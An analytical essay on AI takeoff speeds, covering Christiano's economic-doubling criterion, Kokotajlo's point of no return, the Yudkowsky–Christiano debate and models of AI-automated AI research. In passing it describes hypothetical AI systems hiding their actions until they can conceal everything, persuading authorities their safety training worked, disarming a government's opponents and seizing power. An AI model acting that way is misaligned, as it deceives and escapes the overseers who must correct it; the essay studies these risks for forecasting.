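# Will transformative AI follow a period of ordinary life or arrive as a sudden break?

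## What would count as ordinary life, and what as a sudden break

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading an X-ray. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It has not arrived yet, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, describes it as a plausible future that warrants preparing a policy response. People who expect it disagree about when it will come and what the years just before it will be like. Some expect those years to be visibly strange, with output, jobs and daily life changing faster and faster. Others expect most people to still be living ordinary lives when the change begins. A third group expects only a long accumulation of change, like the one electricity brought.

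In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared transformative AI to the industrial revolution, and later researchers tried to quantify the comparison. According to a later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, his colleague Ajeya Cotra took transformative AI to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. The world economy takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent annual growth, and less than four years at 20 percent.

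Such a definition can describe what AI has done or only what it could do. One version of Cotra's definition is conditional on everyone using the software wherever that would be profitable. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly says that machines able to do every economically valuable task better than humans would fully automate human labour "if implemented". AI could satisfy both definitions while offices and shops looked much as they do now.

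The distinction here is between capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, and diffusion, the spread of that capability into products, firms and habits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Firms then build it into widely used products and routines. It measurably affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states only after that. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

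### Dates and speeds

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, while takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Takeoff could be gradual even if AI arrives soon, or abrupt even if it arrives late. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, has one of the earliest dates in the literature, and Sarma and colleagues note that even it may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Alternatively, AI might stall for thirty years because researchers lack one idea. If somebody found that idea in the 2050s, when computers could already run millions of copies of the resulting AI, the change could take only months.

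The term "slow takeoff" can obscure the difference between how smoothly AI advances and how soon it arrives. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes how its writer long took the term to mean a late date, then came to think that a smooth takeoff would on average be quicker in calendar time. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) explains that if the amount of computing needed to train human-level AI is fixed, a fast takeoff implies a longer wait, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up the work. The words also have no agreed scale. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Many of the "slow" takeoffs in the current debate last a few years and would be moderate on his scale.

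Smooth progress can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay reports that in Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

### Three pictures

The table gives three expectations, each at five years and one year before the year of fastest change. The entries are illustrative, and real forecasts vary around them.

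| Picture | Years before the peak | Capability | World output | Jobs | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible run-up | 5 | AI does many office tasks, with obvious gaps | Grows 5 to 10 percent a year, against a usual 3 | Some occupations shrink quickly | Noticeably different from a few years earlier |
| | 1 | AI does most work that a person can do at a computer | Grows 20 to 50 percent a year | Most people's work has changed or gone | Strange to nearly everyone |
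| Sudden break | 5 | Impressive in tests, or still lacking something essential | Grows about 3 percent | Usual turnover | Ordinary |
| | 1 | Near or past human level, perhaps in one company only | Still grows about 3 percent | Change in a few fields | Ordinary to most people |
| Gradual change | 5 | Better each year | Grows 2 to 4 percent | Tasks shift within jobs | Changes by the decade |
| | 1 | A little better again | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |

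In the last picture the peak hardly exists, and output statistics are a poor guide to how much has changed. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each remade material life while US growth stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century. We would therefore see steady growth whether the world was calm or AI was slowly remaking it.

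Steady technical progress can still produce a sudden break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk most closely associated with the sudden-break view, allows that progress may look continuous in hindsight to someone who knows which quantity to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while onlookers can measure it only vaguely. Its IQ is about 24 after five years and 219 after seven, so nearly everything an onlooker would care about happens in those last two years, even though the growth rate never changes.

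In a mixed case, AI could also progress rapidly inside laboratories while little changes outside. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" because either can happen faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, so a fast capabilities takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. But in Davidson's extreme example, the same barriers keep AI's economic effect near zero until a system that does not share human aims takes power by force, and then the whole impact comes at once. Sarma and colleagues add that outsiders would see little of the progress in such a period until a company decided to release something. People living through the mixed case would find it hard to distinguish from the calm before a sudden break.

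### Christiano's criterion

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic statistics to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if it doesn't. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, mainly because he thinks someone will build a worse but still very useful version of any powerful AI first.

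One objection is that a fast-growing technology would not produce the curve the criterion requires. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part grows quickly from almost nothing, so it barely affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. Output could then jump even if technical progress were slow.

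Christiano answered with a calculation that assumes AI can fully replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. When humans and AI each produce one unit, the total is two. A year later AI produces three units and humans still produce one, so the total has doubled to four. This first one-year doubling happens as AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Four years before it began, AI was producing about one percent of what humans did, so over those four years AI alone took the total from just over one unit to two. Growth in human output pushes that increase past a doubling. The table below adds growth of 3 percent a year in human output and sets human output in year 0 at 100.

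| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 90 | 4% |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | just over 100% |

Output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, so this takeoff is slow, though close to the boundary. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, total output would rise by only about two-thirds in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. In this simple model, the dispute is over whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year.

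A slow takeoff can also give little warning. Davidson treats 5 percent world growth as a sign that something strange is under way and 20 percent as the point at which people struggle to keep up. In the table, growth rises from 5 to 20 percent in about two years. In year −4, five years before the doubling is complete, growth is 4 percent, which could just be a good year. A takeoff that only just meets the criterion therefore has a shorter run-up than the first picture above, and a calm economy five years before the doubling is complete would not rule it out.

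Christiano does not think the real economy is this simple. Human and AI work are partly complementary, so each is worth more alongside the other, and this spreads the gains over a longer period. He gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. Factories and computers also take time to build. AI research could make takeoff faster, because AI labour may concentrate there long before it matters elsewhere. If half of AI output went back into improving AI, progress would speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, well before it did the work of billions. Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance when he proposed the criterion and 40 to 50 percent in this later exchange, with nearly all of that probability close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also expected some reasonable ways of valuing AI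 research to yield a fast takeoff and others a slow one, which greatly weakens the test's main attraction, that anyone could check it.

He suggests watching AI revenue in the meantime. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI becomes transformative, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

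### Whether output is the right clock

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that anyone hoping to influence the AI transition should focus on the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the transition ends, rather than on GDP growth. AI capability would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may need different capabilities, and each would lag behind the capability that causes it. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely linked and that the lags are similar. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to believe either.

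Most of his essay describes ways in which the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the world economy, AI must replace a great many workers, so it must cost less than they do. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't do that, but it could control a political faction. A system with aims its makers did not intend might bring about the point of no return without conquering anybody. It might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, at a time when many respected people were already saying so. Rival states might also hoard their best AI, preventing growth that could have happened.

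Kokotajlo offers a historical precedent, though he warns against leaning on the analogy. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear whose institutions would spread, but world economic growth only picked up strongly around 1850. The example supports the idea that upheaval can come before growth accelerates, but it gives limited support to the idea of a sudden break from a calm world, because life in Mexico had stopped being ordinary long before 1700.

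Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how alarmed people are, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions may not match the pace of economic growth. In one of his scenarios, profitable AI products worry everyone for years, but deployment lags so badly that growth later jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent. In another, a government gathers the country's computers and trains one human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The system quietly disarms the government's opponents with little notice, but its cost and the remaining restrictions keep growth slow enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

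In Kokotajlo's account of a later conversation, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and firms can deploy them in the months or years before much better versions exist. So the disagreement depends on an empirical question, how long it takes for a new capability to be put to use. Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. His argument establishes that the two can happen at different times, but how likely that is depends on his scenarios, which he describes as a brainstorm. Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do, and puts more weight on measures of capability. He still reports output because it tends to move with military power and technological progress. Output remains a reasonable measure of whether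 most people would notice a run-up, but it is a much worse guide to how long anyone has left to act.

### Transformation and catastrophe

A transformation need not be a catastrophe. The problem in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is that, by default, a narrow group that owns the laboratories and data centres captures most of the gains. Economists who study disaster keep it separate from growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a 2024 model by Jones that weighs faster growth against the risk to human survival, and work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which slow adoption can be best for society when the harms are uncertain.

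Many people think a slow takeoff would be safer because it leaves time to learn from mistakes. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well on the whole, but not that it is unambiguously safer, since powerful AI would already have disrupted economies and societies before the most dangerous systems appeared.

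Calling the present a pre-catastrophic stage therefore requires reasons to expect a transformation soon, and separate reasons to expect it to go disastrously wrong, for instance because people fail to control the systems or because somebody uses them to kill. Evidence that AI is improving quickly is relevant to the first expectation but much less so to the second. A catastrophe might also happen without a transformation, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, systems well short of general human ability could pose serious risks in cybersecurity and biological research.

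## The argument over smooth progress and thresholds

Christiano's case for a visible run-up draws on how people develop technologies in general, and it needs no special theory of intelligence. He made it in 2018, in the essay that introduced his criterion. It goes roughly like this:

1. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and they invest more as it becomes more useful.
2. Before anyone builds a system that does something very well, somebody can usually build one that does it slightly worse.
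3. The slightly worse system is already worth deploying.
4. So AI has large effects on the world before it has its largest effects.

In passages debated in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano holds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and enjoyed six months of "absurd profits". He expects AI's output in each field to gradually approach human output and then pass it. The speed of takeoff then depends on how long AI needs to double its impact, which he put at about a year rather than weeks.

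Yudkowsky accepts that after any sudden takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. But he argues that a design with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the impact. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

### Smooth curves and sudden effects

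One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that wants to hide what it is doing. If it can conceal only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, the rest would give it away, so it does nothing suspicious until it can conceal everything. Those two stages might be a few hours apart in development, and an observer would see nothing suspicious before the catastrophe.

A steady trend could have the same result. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, and the step from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. But speed matters more here than smoothness. If the IQ grew by 30 percent a year, getting from 66 to 200 would take more than four years instead of one, and firms would have time to put the intermediate versions to work.

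Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the trend didn't show what the models would be able to do. On one scale of prediction error, a model at 0.95 is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful, and nobody could have known that from the numbers beforehand. Christiano answered that he didn't need an obscure metric and was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark already in use. That makes his view much easier to test than a claim about whichever curve looks smooth in hindsight.

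### The reactor, the aeroplane and the protein program

Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to behave like a nuclear chain reaction, with improvements petering out below some level of ability and compounding above it. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. A reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons dies out within 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows to about 22 million neutrons if each is 1.001 times the size.

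Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In September 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky narrowed the argument to how long a given AI would take to become vastly superhuman by improving itself. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Christiano's rough guess is that the time needed halves every year. At that rate the two systems would be thirteen years apart, and the slower one would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky expects AI to go from never being able to do this to doing it in a short time. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander doubts that the reactor is a good comparison, since AI has no equivalent of the neutrons a reactor loses. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is already over the threshold in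 some sense, and the open question is how quickly it improves.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 is a simpler case. Yudkowsky notes that their earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew," he said in a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra. Cotra, speaking for Christiano's view, replied that the first flight hardly changed travel. The height at which people could fly jumped, but almost nobody had been trying to raise it. Many people were trying to make travel cheaper per mile, and the aeroplane helped with that only after decades of investment. On this view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and we are living through the decades of improvement that follow.

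Cotra seems right about the aeroplane. The example shows a threshold in what a machine can do, but not in its effect on the world. It supports Yudkowsky's view only if AI, unlike the Flyer, can carry out the decades of improvement itself, and quickly. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons come closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. But he thinks even they needed a few more years and tens of billions of dollars after the Manhattan Project before they delivered significantly more destruction per dollar.

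AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky says that, unlike its predecessor AlphaFold, it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, and that it shocked specialists who had already been shocked once. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for and guessed offhand, without defending the guess, that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised by a project that was worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case that somebody had picked because it worked. Yudkowsky also says that neither program had much effect on the world, which weakens his example because it shows a jump in ability but not in impact.

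### Does investment find every intermediate product?

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano implicitly assumes a world without secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel defines as things that are true and knowable but that few people know. If such a secret exists in AI, somebody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the field as a whole was well funded. Companies were investing billions in better software when a team of about fifteen at DeepMind built AlphaGo, which went on to beat the world's best Go players. Even financial markets, which are far easier to enter than the chip industry, reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property firm Evergrande.

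Christiano answers that jumps happen where few people are working. In his account, AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers in producing the best Go programs. He estimated the size of the jump using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of progress at the old rate in about five years. After allowing for better hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he still thought the successor was about ten years ahead of schedule, much more than he had first estimated.

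This is a large concession, and Christiano agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI advanced like that. But he doesn't expect it to, because far more money will be at stake. In 2021 he estimated research spending at roughly $10 billion a year on AI and $100 billion on computer hardware, and he expected trillions before takeoff. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

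The researcher Carl Shulman supports Christiano, arguing that thousands or millions of people contribute to technology and that a single idea has rarely brought an enormous jump in performance. He says AI that speeds up AI research could produce wild acceleration without such a jump, and that a secret algorithm of unprecedented power arriving at just that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the existence of an efficient algorithm for scientific reasoning is a fact about the physical world, and that the history of ships and bridges has no bearing on it. Cotra replied that the historical record is evidence about a different question, namely how often one clever innovation far outperforms the rest when people put a lot of resources into improving something.

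I doubt either side could settle this in advance, because much depends on how one defines a field's boundaries.

In 1903 many people were working on balloons and airships, but very few on powered aeroplanes. Whether aviation was a crowded field therefore depends on whether balloons and airships are counted. Heavy investment in a field makes it less likely that a large opportunity has been overlooked, but doesn't rule it out.

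### Can the weaker system reach the market?

Christiano's argument also assumes that firms can use the weaker system once it exists, and Yudkowsky expects regulation to hinder them. He says a car that drives itself well in 99 percent of situations is almost worthless unless somebody builds a new city with no other cars, and rich countries make it very hard to build anything. He also thinks designing vaccines faster would achieve little, because design already takes about a day and approval takes years. In his view, the company that ends the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car but still lack permission to sell it.

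Cotra answered that chip design, manufacturing and shipping face far less regulation. Christiano added that housing and health care would lag at the start of explosive growth in anyone's scenario, and that factories, solar panels, mining equipment and data centres matter more. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said that if the production of computing capacity were 2.5 percent of the world economy and then quadrupled, that would start to look like part of a sudden takeoff, even though world output rose by no more than 10 percent.

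Christiano expects computer hardware and software to make up 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. So the two men disagree less about this than their tone suggests. Both can imagine a boom concentrated in one set of industries, which people working elsewhere might mainly hear about in the news.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the precedent Yudkowsky returns to most. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the planet. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, neuron numbers roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had fairly dull results, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The essay also makes a deliberately forced comparison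 of timescales, in which the 7 million years since humans split from chimpanzees are about the same share of 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of AI's history since 1955. Takeoff on that timetable would be fast, because an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities could not double the economy.

Christiano calls this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but he thinks it fails because evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for producing technology. Simple changes that would have made them far better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap overnight, but a company that cared about profit would never have left such an easy gain unused. AI developers do care about usefulness, so they should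 make such gains as they go.

Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability. He still thinks human evolution proves that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up a huge range of new abilities at once. His reason is that natural selection could have added only a modest number of genes in the time humans took to evolve from such a mind. AI developers could stumble on a similar change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

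Christiano and Yudkowsky then argued about what the change was. Christiano suspected it was mostly brain size, along with adjustments of the kind primates had already been accumulating. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have larger brains than humans, and that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. But when Cotra pressed him, he said his model did not require a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and humans. He was much surer that the ancestors of humans had better algorithms than dinosaurs did.

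Human evolution is a weaker precedent for a sudden break if most of the important innovations came tens of millions of years before humans and the last stretch was largely brain growth. It would then look more like the recent history of AI, in which developers have found a good design and made it bigger. Growth could still carry a system over a threshold, as the jump from chimpanzees to humans shows. But that jump is a single case, and evolution selected for different things than AI companies aim for.

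### Are language models the wrong precursor?

The case for a run-up assumes that present AI systems are early versions of the transformative ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in an exchange with Christiano in 2023. He expected language models to level off as assistants to clever people. He thought they were good at recombining concepts from their training data but not at inventing new concepts and repeatedly building on them without going astray. He expected a different kind of system to do that, and thought it might become vastly superhuman within two years of people generally learning how such systems work. If he is right, the commercial success of language models is not evidence about takeoff.

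Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2021, when he described the pattern-learning of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as wide but shallow. But in a conversation with Ngo, he acknowledged that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

Christiano wanted to know where AI revenue would level off before a fast takeoff. Someone who believes in fast takeoff might expect it to peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. Christiano put revenue from large general models at about $1 billion in 2023, which ruled out the lowest two of the six, so the evidence favoured slow takeoff by 3 to 2. Revenue of $100 billion would favour slow takeoff by 3 to 1.

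Byrnes rejected the range. He said that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have doubted that limited AI could earn $1 billion or been surprised when it did. He is right that the odds depend on a range he never proposed. The more serious problem for his view is that it gets harder to defend as language models do more original work, and they do far more now than in 2023. He said at the time that he could be totally wrong.

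### How short timelines make takeoff fast

Kokotajlo predicts a fast takeoff without assuming any threshold in the technology. By Christiano's criterion, takeoff is slow only if systems short of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, spread widely enough and for long enough to double world output over four years. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within a few years, too soon for weaker systems to produce that doubling, and expects output to double in a year or less once it exists.

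Suppose the world economy's first one-year doubling began in January 2030. To finish before then, a four-year doubling would have to start by January 2026. If the economy grew by 3 percent in each of 2026 and 2027, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of 2028 and 2029 to double in time.

The same reasoning works in reverse. Someone confident of a slow takeoff can look at ordinary growth and conclude that superintelligence must be some years off, and Kokotajlo suspects that Christiano and Cotra have partly reasoned this way. Both versions also assume that superintelligence would affect output quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* supports this assumption by suggesting that human-level AI could handle its own introduction into a firm, doing the IT department's work and planning staff training. But it also considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay.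 If regulators held even superintelligence back for several years, output might double over four years first, and an early arrival would still lead to a slow takeoff.

Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff rose from 30 percent in 2018 to between 40 and 50 percent in his comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He gave the new figure alongside his calculation for an economy in which AI output triples every year. When his figure was about 30 percent, he gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. In 2023 he also said he saw a 50 percent chance, up from 25 percent, that scaling up present methods would lead to transformation soon. If Kokotajlo is right, that increase alone should raise the probability of a fast takeoff.

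### Where the predictions differ

| What to watch | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output growing 10 percent in a year because of AI, before any catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, and a point for Christiano if it happens |
| Investment in AI | Reaches trillions of dollars, with revenue probably in the trillions too | Regulation keeps profits, and so investment, well below that |
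| Progress from human level to far beyond it on a given task | Slow on many tasks | Takes less and less time |
| Design of the best systems | Routine improvements and greater scale, with predictable gains | A single new idea can still have a large effect |
| The system that transforms the world | Others could do nearly the same thing years earlier | Possibly an odd prototype at the edge of the field |

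These differences were hard to turn into bets. Cotra suggested picking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano would both claim the same trend as support for their views. For instance, he regarded it as his own prediction that AI would take less and less time to go from matching humans to far surpassing them, but Christiano could extrapolate that trend too.

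Individual results did not settle much either. In October 2021 Yudkowsky called one finding "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. By his and Christiano's account, he suggested two weeks later that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if its reported results were true.

They did eventually agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which Yudkowsky thought AI was somewhat more likely to win by the middle of the decade than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. That is slight evidence for Yudkowsky, but smooth progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same result. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction would come true only at the very end, too late to settle a bet. Christiano predicts that the economy will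 change before then, so each year in which AI gets much more capable and world output stays on trend counts a little against his view.

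## The argument from AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to take over its own improvement eventually, and much of their dispute is about how fast things would move from then on. Economists and forecasters have since tried to answer that with growth models. The process they model goes like this:

1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next.
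2. The research produces better software, meaning better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained system.
3. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones.
4. Those researchers improve the software again, and sooner.

A company could go round this loop many times in data centres it already owns, without a new chip factory, which is why the argument matters so much to people who expect a sudden break. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the self-sustaining version a software-driven intelligence explosion. AI companies report that AI already speeds up their own research, so a weak version of the loop is already running.

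The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could "design even better machines" and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), Ray Solomonoff first discussed self-improving AI in terms of hyperbolic growth in 1985. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, rather than staying constant as it does in exponential growth.

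In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over tasks gradually instead of arriving as a single ultraintelligent machine. Davidson splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more "effective compute" it takes to get from AI that can do 20 percent of them to AI that can do them all. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As AI takes over more tasks, effective compute grows faster, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner.

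### When the loop gains speed

Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on a ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

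If r is 1.2, the research needed rises by a factor of 1.78 while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling takes 89 percent as long. If r is 0.7, the research needed rises by a factor of 2.69 and the next doubling takes 35 percent longer. The table assumes a first doubling of six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
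| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years | Keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 38 months | Runs away after about 55 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 19.8 months | Runs away after about 20.5 months |

In the runaway cases, software progress is at first only a little faster than a steady pace. With r at 1.2, software doubles five times in the first two years, compared with four at a steady pace. By the end of the fourth year it is doubling about every three weeks, and all the remaining doublings happen within the next seven months. Even with r at 2, software doubles only about two and a half times in the first year, compared with two at a steady pace.

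In the formula, "runs away" means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which no real system can do. Genewein and colleagues note that in natural systems frictions usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches the limit, though nobody knows when they would start to slow AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include a ceiling in their model. They guess, partly by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn, that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI first automates all AI research. As software nears the ceiling, r falls, and in their central case progress speeds up at first but starts slowing once software has improved by a few factors of ten.

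The table also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden think doubling research labour would speed up progress by only about 23 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share computing power. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, their estimate means software would take almost fifteen years to run away, instead of under five.

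They still expect a fast explosion because they start from a much shorter doubling time. By their broad measure, which counts gains in ability as well as efficiency, software was already doubling every three months. They expect full automation of research to make that eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about eleven days. If one ignores the ceiling, the same formula then reaches infinity in about eleven months. The outcome therefore depends on how much the first fully automated research team speeds up progress, as well as on r.

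### How well anyone knows r

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with earlier ones, including one that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho based on chess programs, and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Data | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
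| Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The agreement on values near 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from image-recognition software. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer try ideas on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Most of these adjustments are judgment calls, and stopping at a different one would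 greatly change the forecast.

Even the rate of past progress is uncertain. Tadepalli's main source estimates that running efficiency improved about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Another of his sources tested particular innovations by retraining old designs with and without them. It accounted for a total efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but most of that came from changes whose benefit depends on training at large scale. The other changes improved efficiency about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9 percent a year. If that were the right rate for a company with a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion.

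Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments. Until somebody runs them, the estimates justify treating a runaway as a serious possibility, but not expecting one.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The simple formula treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability, which has a broader meaning elsewhere in this debate, is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

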